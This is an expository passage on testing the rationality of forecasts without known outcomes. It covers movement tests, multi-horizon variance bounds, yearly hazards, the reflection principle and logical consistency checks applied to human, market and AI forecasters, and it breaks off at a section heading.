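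Base-rate neglect and overreaction both give a ratio above 1. A tester who knew the rational figures could distinguish them, because overreaction makes the forecaster too certain and base-rate neglect leaves it too uncertain. Those figures are rarely available outside a laboratory, so the test usually shows only whether beliefs moved too much or too little.

The biases in the table are severe, but milder ones also affect the ratio. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of longer paths, a β of 1.15 gave a ratio of 1.16. An α of 0.85 gave 1.66, because a forecaster that keeps discounting its old evidence never settles on a belief.

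A forecaster can also fail the test by starting from the wrong probability, even if it revises without bias. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster that says 70% when the true chance is 50%, and then learns the outcome. Its movement averages 0.29, more than its uncertainty reduction of 0.21. By contrast, the forecaster that assumes a 5% hazard when the true hazard is 2% starts too close to 50%, at 40.1%, and its first-year movement is only 69% of its uncertainty reduction.

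### Comparison with the lagged-revision regression

The four biases in the table pull forecasts towards 50% or push them away from it. The lagged-revision regression relies on the last revision, which is only a rough guide to this distortion. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 paths with milder versions of the biases and counted how often each test detected a problem.

| Bias | Movement test | Lagged-revision regression |
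|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 100% | 87% |

The movement test is well suited to detecting these biases, and Augenblick and Rabin don't claim that it is better than the regression in general. The regression would probably be better at detecting a forecaster that overshoots one month and corrects itself the next.

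### Evidence from forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the uncertainty they removed when the outcome was included as the last step of each path, and 32% more when it was left out.

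Random errors in reporting also add movement, and a tester can correct for them. But to explain the 20% excess, these errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which seems too large. Excess movement also appeared to be a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

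The second dataset came from FanGraphs, a baseball website that recalculates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, movement was 93.1% of uncertainty reduction. The shortfall is small, but with over 900,000 forecasts it is more than nine standard errors from zero. The site's algorithm bases its estimates on how often teams won from similar positions over about the previous ten years. Those estimates could be wrong if the game has changed since then, or if the algorithm uses a fact at one point in a game but not later. Augenblick and Rabin note that the algorithm is well calibrated, so a calibration check would have missed the problem.

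Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came much closer to passing the test. Across 286,257 sporting events, they moved 4.6% more than the uncertainty they removed, and the excess fell to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small bets.

By far the largest excess comes from Brown and Chan's study of wage expectations. They used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks Americans about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months. Respondents give the chance that its pay will fall into each of six ranges, and some answer again four months later. Among 2,456 people, average movement summed over the six ranges was 0.9363 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.1807, so movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction. When the six ranges were merged into two, it was 566%.

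Much of this movement came from people who later expected pay they had earlier ruled out. One respondent saw no chance of an offer above $33,000, then in the next survey gave a 90% chance of one above $36,000. Between 22% and 37% of the revisions included such a jump, depending on how high a probability counts as likely.

Brown and Chan calculate that misreporting alone could explain the result only if people typically put 58 points of probability in the wrong pay ranges. The result still calls for caution because most respondents had jobs and were not looking for new ones, so the question was largely hypothetical for them. Each survey also asked about a new four-month period, so the answers are not strictly fixed-event forecasts, and the test is valid only if the offers each person could expect stayed much the same between surveys. Brown and Chan could check this only for the group as a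 whole.

### Weak and strong evidence

A ratio close to 1 can hide opposite mistakes that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. In their first experiment, 500 participants saw one card from either a green deck, with more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, with more diamonds than spades. They estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The researchers made the evidence stronger or weaker by changing the mix of suits.

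Nearly everyone revised in the right direction, but on average participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Starting from even odds, if S is the logarithm of the odds that a card justifies, they responded on average as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. By this formula, a card that justifies a forecast of 55% would lead to one of 56.5%, while a card that justifies 90% would lead to only 83%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at about 64%. Earlier experiments of this type mostly found underreaction, perhaps because they hardly ever tested weak evidence. In the 21 papers covered by one review, no single piece of evidence justified a forecast below 60%.

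Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat most evidence as moderately strong. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to forecast the winner of an imaginary game. The fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on who wins, and too little to baskets in the fourth.

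The researchers could not calculate the correct forecast in real markets, so they used the movement test, with the time remaining as a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. They examined betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both, movement was generally greater than uncertainty reduction early on and smaller near the end. For the options, this changed about two weeks before they expired.

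Option prices are harder to interpret than forecasts because they also reflect attitudes to risk. An investor may pay more for a contract that pays out in a crash because money would be worth more to them then, even if they think a crash is unlikely. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) calculates how much movement this could explain. Suppose the probability implied by prices swings between 90% and 10%, and investors value a dollar nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Their actual beliefs would then swing between 50% and about 1%, and swings that large should still be rare.

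For the S&P 500, Augenblick and Lazarus found that investors would generally have to be implausibly risk-averse to explain the movement, even after a correction for trading noise. Under the tighter version of their test, there were many cases that no level of risk aversion could explain. Their calculation assumes that attitudes to risk stay roughly constant over the life of an option. Large swings in those attitudes could also produce excess movement, but Augenblick and Lazarus found no link between the excess and measures of such swings, while they did find a strong link with measures of overreaction.

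Most news about an event ten years away is weak evidence, so people may well revise long-range forecasts too much. The options data can't confirm this, because they cover months rather than years. The pattern also has exceptions. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) use a model and experiments to argue that people who overlook several features of the evidence at once can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak.

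## Do forecasts for different dates and horizons fit together?

Tests of revisions track forecasts of one event as it gets closer. On a single day, a forecaster can also answer questions about many dates, and its answers about 2027 limit what it can rationally say about 2036. Some of these limits apply to each event separately, while others appear only when a tester compares many forecasts at short and long horizons.

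### Forecasts should vary more as the horizon shortens

Suppose someone forecasts the chance of rain for every day of next April. A year ahead, they should give almost the same figure for each day. If they forecast each day the evening before, their figures should vary widely, because they will know much more. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turned this idea into a set of tests, several of which need no outcomes.

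Say that a forecaster makes three forecasts of each of many outcomes: L three years ahead, M two years ahead and S one year ahead. The variance (Var) of a set of forecasts is their average squared distance from their mean. The covariance (Cov) of two quantities is positive if one tends to be above its average when the other is. Rational forecasts satisfy these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
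|---|---|
| Var(L) ≤ Var(M) ≤ Var(S) | Forecasts vary more across cases as the outcome gets closer |
| Average of (S − M)² ≤ average of (S − L)² | Older forecasts are further from the latest one |
| Cov(L, S) ≤ Cov(M, S) | Older forecasts have less in common with the latest one |
| Var(M − L) ≤ 2 × Cov(S, M − L) | Revisions are large only if later forecasts bear them out |

Patton and Timmermann also list a condition on the covariance between S and the revisions leading up to it, but this is the condition on Cov(L, S) rearranged. Three other conditions use the outcome instead of S. For example, average squared errors should be larger at longer horizons. S can replace the outcome because the two have the same average, given what the forecaster knew earlier.

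The condition on variances follows from the martingale property. S is M plus a revision that M cannot predict, so

Var(S) = Var(M) + Var(S − M).

The variance of the forecasts therefore cannot fall as the horizon shortens, and it rises by the average squared revision. For probabilities, that rise also equals the average reduction in uncertainty, which gives the equality that Augenblick and Rabin's movement test checks. Testing that equality is stricter than checking that the variance doesn't fall, but it requires repeated forecasts of the same events. A tester can sometimes compare variances using forecasts of different events, all made on one day.

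The condition on the size of revisions is good at detecting noise. For a rational forecaster, the variance of the revision M − L equals the revision's covariance with S, and the condition allows up to twice that covariance. Suppose that rational revisions have a standard deviation of 5 points, so their variance and their covariance with S are both 25. Adding random noise to M raises the variance but leaves the covariance at 25. The forecaster breaks the condition once the variance passes 50, which happens when the noise has a standard deviation of more than 5 points.

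### Regressing late forecasts on early ones

Patton and Timmermann also propose regressions that need no outcomes. The simplest fits a line that predicts the short-horizon forecast from the long-horizon one:

S = a + b × L + an unpredictable remainder.

For a rational forecaster, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is 0.5, the long-range forecasts were typically twice as far from the average as they should have been.

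A fuller version, the optimal revision regression, also includes the revisions made along the way:

S = a + b × L + c × (M − L) + an unpredictable remainder.

Here *b* and *c* should both be 1. In the example with noise in M, *c* falls to 0.5 when the noise reaches 5 points. The condition on the size of revisions allows *c* to be as low as 0.5, so the regression can detect smaller amounts of noise. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons* (Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk, 2011) points out that subtracting M from both sides turns the regression into a test of whether the forecaster's oldest forecast and earlier revisions predict its latest revision. This is Nordhaus's test with the level of the oldest forecast added.

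### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume that the forecaster reports its expected value for the outcome, which minimizes the expected penalty under a squared-error rule such as the Brier score.

If the forecasts at different horizons concern different dates, the bounds also require the quantity to be stationary, meaning that its average and variability stay the same over time. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the fall in US economic volatility around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 for growth in 1983 could easily have had a larger expected error than one made at the same time for 1985, even though its horizon was two years shorter. Comparing successive forecasts of the same outcome avoids this problem, because any change in volatility then affects every horizon equally.

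A forecaster that uses a different method for each horizon can easily break the bounds. In Patton and Timmermann's example, a quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with its value one quarter earlier and 0.85 with its value two quarters earlier. A forecaster that fits a separate rule for each horizon, using only the latest value, produces one-quarter forecasts with 25% of the quantity's variance and two-quarter forecasts with 72%. The two-quarter forecasts vary more, so the forecaster fails the test. It could improve its one-quarter forecasts by keeping the two-quarter forecast it had already made for the same date. An AI system that answers each question in a separate conversation could have a similar problem.

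Using one wrong model consistently at every horizon can also break the bounds. The average squared revision should be larger over a longer gap between forecasts. But if the same forecaster applies its one-quarter rule repeatedly to reach longer horizons, the average squared revision is 0.19 between the two-quarter and one-quarter forecasts and only 0.16 between the three-quarter and one-quarter forecasts (taking the quantity's variance as 1).

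### Simulations and central-bank forecasts

Patton and Timmermann tried the tests on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations of a series resembling US inflation. They then added two kinds of noise to otherwise optimal forecasts. One kind had the same variance at every horizon, equal to 70% of the variance of inflation, and the other grew with the horizon. The table shows how often each outcome-free test rejected rationality when the datasets contained forecasts at four horizons. The tests were designed to reject optimal forecasts at most 10% of the time.

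| Test | Optimal forecasts | Equal noise | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance falls with horizon | 2.0% | 6.0% | 45.2% |
| Squared revisions grow with the gap | 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Covariance with latest forecast | 1.2% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Size of revisions | 3.8% | 98.5% | 72.7% |
| Optimal revision regression | 10.8% | 100% | 66.1% |

Equal noise raises the variance at every horizon by the same amount, so comparing variances hardly helps to detect it. When the noise grows with the horizon, the long-range forecasts vary too much. The variance test detected this in every dataset with eight horizons. The regression's detection rate fell to 53.9% with eight horizons, so a tester should run several of these tests.

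Patton and Timmermann then tested the Greenbook forecasts, which the staff of the US Federal Reserve prepare for its policymakers. They used forecasts for 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000, made zero to five quarters ahead. A conventional regression of outcomes on the shortest-horizon forecasts showed no significant fault. The outcome-free tests, combined with a correction for running several at once, rejected rationality for economic growth (p below 0.001) and for one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator (p = 0.047). The combined result for consumer prices was not significant (p = 0.108), although the optimal revision regression alone rejected rationality (p = 0.022).

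For the GDP deflator, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, which rational forecasts should not do. But this evidence depended heavily on the sample, because the p-value of the variance test rose from 0.026 to 0.554 when Patton and Timmermann added ten quarters for which some forecasts were missing. Greenbook forecasts are also often based on an assumed path for interest rates, so they may differ from what the staff expected. A test could then reject the forecasts even if the staff were rational.

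### Criticisms of the tests

In *Comment*, published in the same journal as Patton and Timmermann's paper, Croushore (2012) praised the tests for sparing economists the difficult choice of which version of an official statistic to treat as the outcome. But he pointed out that the tests can show a forecast is not optimal without showing how to improve it. By contrast, a forecaster who learns that its forecasts are 2 points too high on average can subtract 2 points. This criticism applies more to the inequalities than to the regressions, since a slope of 0.5 on long-range forecasts suggests moving them halfway to the average. Even so, as Croushore notes, corrections that work on past data often fail on new forecasts.

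Croushore also doubted that economic data are stationary. In January 1996, US statisticians changed how they calculated GDP and reclassified some government purchases as investment. A large revision to a forecast around that time could have been a rational response to these changes. A large revision to an AI forecast could also be rational if the organisers of a test change how a question will be resolved.

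He was also concerned that the results might depend on the period studied, as he had found for simpler tests of bias. In *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) developed regression tests that allow for such changes over time. They found more evidence against the rationality of the Greenbook and private survey forecasts than earlier studies had.

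Patton and Timmermann's simulated forecasters knew the exact process behind the data, but real forecasters who use statistical models have to estimate it. Hoogerheide and colleagues instead simulated forecasters who used the right kind of model but estimated its parameters from 1,000 observations. The optimal revision regression rejected 11.6% of these forecasters, when it should have rejected 5%. To correct this, the researchers simulated many datasets from the estimated model, re-estimated the model on each one, and measured how large the test statistic gets when the model is right. This lowered the rejection rate to 4.6%, and the test still detected a moderately wrong model 93% of the time.

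This remedy requires a model that can generate artificial histories, so a tester can't directly use it on a language model. Hoogerheide and colleagues also show that the regression can miss a badly wrong estimate of uncertainty. In their simplest model, a forecaster could greatly misjudge how widely outcomes vary around its forecasts without changing the test result.

### Long-range probabilities and base rates

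For yes-or-no questions, the variance condition limits how far long-range forecasts can be from the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. Suppose 20% of a large set of similar events happen. Ten years ahead, a rational forecaster might give 15% to half of them and 25% to the rest, for a variance of 0.0025. One year ahead, it might give 5% to half and 35% to the rest, for a variance of 0.0225. With perfect foresight, the variance would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

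Suppose another forecaster gives some events a 5% chance and others 35%, ten years ahead. One year ahead, its forecasts average 15% for the events it first gave 5%, and 25% for those it first gave 35%. The regression of late forecasts on early ones has a slope of one third, so the ten-year forecasts were three times as far from the base rate as they should have been.

Following the same events would take nine years, but a tester can look for the fault in one day by asking about different events one year and ten years ahead. This works only if the two groups of questions are comparable. Questions about whether something will happen by a given date are unsuitable, because an event is more likely to happen within ten years than within one, so the base rates differ. Questions about periods of equal length are better, such as whether each of 100 countries will have a recession in 2027 and whether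 each will have one in 2036. Stationarity then means that recessions will be about as common, and about as predictable, in the 2030s as they are now.

Rational long-range forecasts can differ substantially from the overall base rate. Some countries may have far more frequent recessions than others for decades, and a good forecaster would take that into account even ten years ahead. The condition is only that the forecaster's ten-year forecasts should not vary more than its one-year forecasts.

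### Stated uncertainty should shrink

Some forecasts are about quantities, such as inflation next year, and include a range or a probability for each of several ranges. The uncertainty in such a forecast is the variance of the outcomes it allows for. For a rational forecaster,

uncertainty now = average uncertainty later + variance of the revision.

Uncertainty should therefore shrink on average as the date approaches, though surprising news can sometimes increase it. The formula also links the width of the ranges to the size of the revisions. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a figure for 2036 has a standard deviation of 20 points today, and it expects that to fall to 19 points in a year. Its revision over the year should then have a standard deviation of √(400 − 361), or about 6 points. If its central forecasts typically jump by 15 points a year, either its ranges are too narrow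 or its revisions are too large.

*An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) tested whether forecasters' uncertainty shrinks, using surveys by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. These surveys ask professionals every quarter for the chances that growth, inflation and, in Europe, unemployment will fall into various ranges that year. Sebastiano Manzan had earlier applied the optimal revision regression to forecasters' stated uncertainty and concluded that most of them were irrational. When Clements and colleagues ran that regression on their own data, it rejected rationality for 70% to 100% of forecasters.

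They argue that the regression is the wrong test here because it checks whether revisions are unpredictable. That is the right standard for a central forecast, but revisions to uncertainty should be partly predictable because uncertainty should fall. When they tested only whether uncertainty declined, they rejected rationality for at most 17% of the US forecasters and 14% of the European ones. These results give limited support for rationality, since many forecasters had supplied only seven or so complete years of forecasts and the test probably misses many faults in samples that small. The longest horizon was also only about a year.

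### Deadlines and yearly hazards

An event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2036, so its probability by 2030 cannot be higher than its probability by 2036. This is the simplest logical check that researchers apply to related questions, and they can also train AI forecasters to satisfy it. But forecasts for a set of deadlines can pass this check and still imply something implausible.

Converting the deadlines to yearly hazards makes this visible. Let F(s) and F(t) be the probabilities that the event happens by the end of years s and t, with t the later. The chance that it has not happened by the end of t, given that it had not happened by the end of s, is (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(s)). If the hazard is the same in each of the t − s years between them, then

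yearly hazard = 1 − [(1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(s))]^(1/(t − s)).

For example, suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Deadline (end of year) | Probability | Chance since previous deadline, if not before | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2030 | 30% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 2036 | 45% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| 2040 | 50% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

A gradual decline like this is often reasonable. If the forecaster is unsure whether the hazard is high or low, each year without the event is evidence that it is low.

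Suppose the forecaster gives 30% by 2030 and 31% by 2040. These answers are coherent, but they imply a hazard of about 8.5% a year until 2030 and 0.14% a year afterwards. If the hazard stayed at 8.5%, the probability by 2040 would be 71%. Rounding can't explain the drop in the hazard. Even if the unrounded forecasts were 29.5% and 31.5%, the later hazard would be only 0.29% a year.

A forecaster could have a good reason for such a fall in the hazard. For example, the event might be the passage of a bill that will lapse in 2030. Uncertainty about the hazard could also explain the fall, but only if it were extreme. If the forecaster thinks the event either has some constant hazard or is impossible, then to get 30% by 2030 and 31% by 2040 it would need to put a 31% chance on a hazard of about 58% a year and a 69% chance on the event being impossible. Those beliefs might be reasonable about a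 product that a company has promised to launch soon, but they would be strange about the risk of a war. If the forecaster can't give a reason, it probably answered the two questions without comparing them, though the hazards alone don't show which answer is wrong.

Forecasts for different deadlines also imply how later forecasts should change. In the table, the forecaster gives 10% by 2027 and 45% by 2036. If the event hasn't happened by the first deadline, the forecast for 2036 should on average be (45 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 38.9%. Other news will push individual forecasts above or below that figure. But if a tester asks about many events with similar deadlines, and the average a year later among those that haven't happened is still 45%, the forecaster hasn't lowered its forecasts as its earlier answers implied it should.

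### Asking a forecaster about its own future forecasts

A tester can also ask a forecaster today what it expects to forecast in a year. By the martingale property, the probability-weighted average of its possible forecasts must equal today's forecast. The tester needs a probability for each possible forecast, because the most likely one may differ from the average, as it does for the event with a constant 5% hazard. The possibilities must also include the event having already happened by then.

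Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today and then answers as follows:

| Possible forecast in a year | Chance of giving it | Chance × forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (event has happened) | 8% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 42% | 12.6% |
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Average | | 35.1% |

The average is 5 points above today's forecast, so the forecaster should change either today's forecast or its expectations about next year's forecast. The answers also give an expected squared revision of about 0.054. A year later, the tester can compare expected and actual squared revisions over many questions.

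The same rule limits how likely a large rise can be. If today's forecast is 10%, the chance that next year's will be 50% or more is at most 20%, because 20% × 50% is already 10%. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* discusses people who become much more worried about the dangers of AI whenever a company releases a better system. This is reasonable if the progress surprised them. But someone who already expects better systems, and expects to be more worried on average once they arrive, should be more worried now.

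The tester has to fix the date of the later forecast in advance. Pruss (2023) explains why with a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable engineer will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. There is certain to be a time after 8 a.m. when the engineer has not yet come, and an afternoon visit will then seem more likely than it did at first. But nobody can name such a time in advance, because the engineer may have come by then. If every hour is equally likely, then at 9 a.m. there is a 1/8 chance that the engineer has come and the probability of an afternoon visit has fallen to 0, and a 7/8 chance that it has risen to 4/7, so the average is still 1/2.

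Behind this test is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in the 1980s:

P(event | my later forecast will be r) = r.

Under this principle, if you learned only that you would give an event a 70% chance next year, you should give it 70% now. This implies that today's forecast must equal the average of your possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. The principle also applies to each possible later forecast separately. A tester could therefore ask, "If you knew that your forecast in a year would be 70%, what would it be today?" Any answer other than 70% violates the principle, even if the average is right.

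The principle makes sense only if the forecaster trusts its later judgement. The best-known counterexample, which van Fraassen (1995) discusses, resembles the story of Ulysses. He knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement, so he had no reason to adopt the beliefs he expected to hold while hearing it. Spohn (2023) writes that philosophers now accept that the principle holds only under restrictions. The forecaster must expect to keep its present information and to respond sensibly to what it learns.

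An AI system may have good reason to doubt this, since its developer could replace it within the year with a model that reasons differently. It would be better to ask what a careful forecaster would say with all the system's present information plus a year of news.

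## Do answers to logically related questions agree?

Questions about different events can limit each other's answers, just as questions about different deadlines for one event can. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which until the outcomes are known.

### Catching errors without knowing the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing AI systems that may know more than their testers by looking for contradictions in their answers. For example, suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could have checked that figure at the time. But a team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the system must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two probabilities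 is wrong.

Researchers first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so it shouldn't change the engine's evaluation. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then cut this to 0% after Black made the move Leela itself recommended, so at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

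Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers reworded a question, GPT-4's answers differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower.

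GPT-4 seemed to do worst on Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. Its answers strongly violated this rule in 59% of cases. But the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products before applying their cutoff of 0.2, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation.

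### Ten checks for yes-or-no forecasts

Paleka and colleagues (2024) built ten consistency checks for yes-or-no questions. In the table, P(A) is the forecaster's probability for event A.

| Check | Condition | Example of answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% and 70% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 30% and 30% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 20% by 2030, 35% by 2036 |
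| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 70%, 60%; both 45% |
| Disjunction | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 50%, 20%; either 60% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% + 20% = 60% + 10% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% = 50% + 10% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 50% × 40% × 50% = 10% |
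| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 17% = 20% × 70% + 10% × 30% |

The conjunction check sets a minimum and a maximum for the probability that two events both happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the United States passes a certain AI law before 2028 and a 60% chance that Canada adopts a national AI policy by then. Those chances add up to 130%, which is 30 points over 100%, so the chance of both must be at least 30%. It can't be more than 60%, because both events together can't be likelier than Canada's policy alone.

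Expected evidence applies the martingale property to a single piece of news. Suppose the question is whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the news is whether the Democrats win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. Before the election, the forecaster gives the probability it would assign after each result. If it gives 20% after a Democratic win, 10% otherwise, and a 70% chance of that win, it should give 17% now. An answer of 30% would contradict the other three.

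A single check is easy to pass. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the "but", conditional and chained conditional checks. For example, the conditional check requires the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, to equal the probability of both. That product is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%.

### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

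To compare forecasters, a tester also needs to know how serious each contradiction is. One approach is to treat the probabilities as betting prices. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. At those prices it would pay $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 and together return exactly $1, so the forecaster is certain to lose $0.10.

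A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) draws on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

If the forecaster's prices never changed, a trader could make unlimited profit from any contradiction by repeating the bet. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a logarithmic market maker, a type of automated trader that changes its price as people trade with it. Its starting price is the forecaster's probability f. Someone who moves the price to p earns log(p/f) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. For example, someone who moves the price from 50% to 60% would earn 18 cents if the event happens and lose 22 cents if it doesn't. The forecaster's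 inconsistency score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee.

For negation, let f be the forecaster's probability for the event and g its probability for the opposite. The trader moves these prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The trader's total profit is

log(p / f) + log(p / (1 − g)) if the event happens, and

log((1 − p) / (1 − f)) + log((1 − p) / g) if it does not.

Raising p increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

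p / (1 − p) = √(f(1 − g)) / √((1 − f)g).

Putting this p back into either expression gives

guaranteed profit = −2 log[√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)].

If the answers are coherent, g is 1 − f, so the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For answers of 50% and 60%, the bracket is about 0.995 and the profit is 1 cent. The trader would move the prices to about 45% and 55%, which could also be used as corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the answers allow a guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more.

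Now suppose the forecaster gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite. The sum is also 10 points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 5.7 cents, more than five times as much. The answer of 89% implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, yet the forecaster also put that chance at 1%. Someone buying insurance against the event not happening would get two prices that differ by a factor of 11. In the milder case, the forecaster put the chance of the event at both 50% and 40%, a difference that would matter much less to most decisions.

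Andrews suggests a different measure that fixes the prices but limits the total size of the bets to $1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the largest guaranteed profit. For negation, this profit is always half the gap, so both of these contradictions count as equally serious.

Andrews's measure has the advantage of testing a whole set of answers at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three rival candidates a 50% chance of winning an election, and any two of them a 0% chance of both winning. Every pair passes the conjunction check, but the three chances add up to 150%. Andrews's calculation would reveal the contradiction if it included all the answers.

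### Allowing for noise

Strictly, any gap breaks the rules of probability. But language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, and a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next may still be useful. Paleka and colleagues therefore use another measure, which they call frequentist, to judge whether a contradiction is larger than a reasonable amount of noise would explain.

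They imagine a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. If the true probability is p, the variance of its answer is p(1 − p)/n. The forecaster runs new simulations for each question, so even a forecaster with a perfect model of the world would contradict itself slightly. For negation, the measure is

|f + g − 1| / √(f(1 − f) + g(1 − g)),

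with a tiny constant added under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400, and count a contradiction as a failure if it is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero. Noise alone would exceed this only 1% of the time. Answers of 50% and 59% just pass, while 50% and 60% fail.

| Answers for event and opposite | Guaranteed profit | Standard deviations from zero | Andrews's measure |
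|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | $0.0001 | 0.3 | $0.005 |
| 50% and 60% | $0.010 | 2.9 | $0.05 |
| 89% and 1% | $0.057 | 6.1 | $0.05 |
| 0% and 90% | $0.105 | 6.6 | $0.05 |

The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is, but the real noise in a model's answers could be larger or smaller. A tester can measure this noise by repeating questions. Fluri and colleagues asked their models identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) repeated every question to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what its noise would produce.

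### How the questions are made

Paleka and colleagues automated nearly all of the work. They took base questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had language models write more from news articles and lists of topics. GPT-4o combined the base questions into tuples, which are sets of logically related questions. For example, a negation tuple contains a question and its opposite, and a conditional tuple contains questions about A, B given A, and both A and B.

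Random combinations of questions would often be absurd, so a model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each check. For example, a question about who wins an American election can sensibly be combined with one about economic growth the next year, but not with one about the deadlift record.

Another model call then verified the logic, because a badly written tuple can make a sound forecaster appear to contradict itself. For example, the verification instructions reject the inference that if half the world's people live in Asia in 2050, Asia must have at least 3 billion residents, because that depends on the world's population that year.

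Finally, the forecaster answered each question in a separate query, so it could not adjust its answers to fit the rest of the tuple. The test therefore measures whether its answers are compatible when it receives one question at a time, which is how users usually submit them.

Recent models seem to write logically related questions reliably. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate them and another model to judge them. The judge rejected only one of 1,581 negations, but 35 of 404 partitions (sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen). The researchers checked 150 approved sets by hand, 50 of each type, and found no errors, which suggests that fewer than 6% of the approved sets of each type are faulty.

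### How often models contradict themselves

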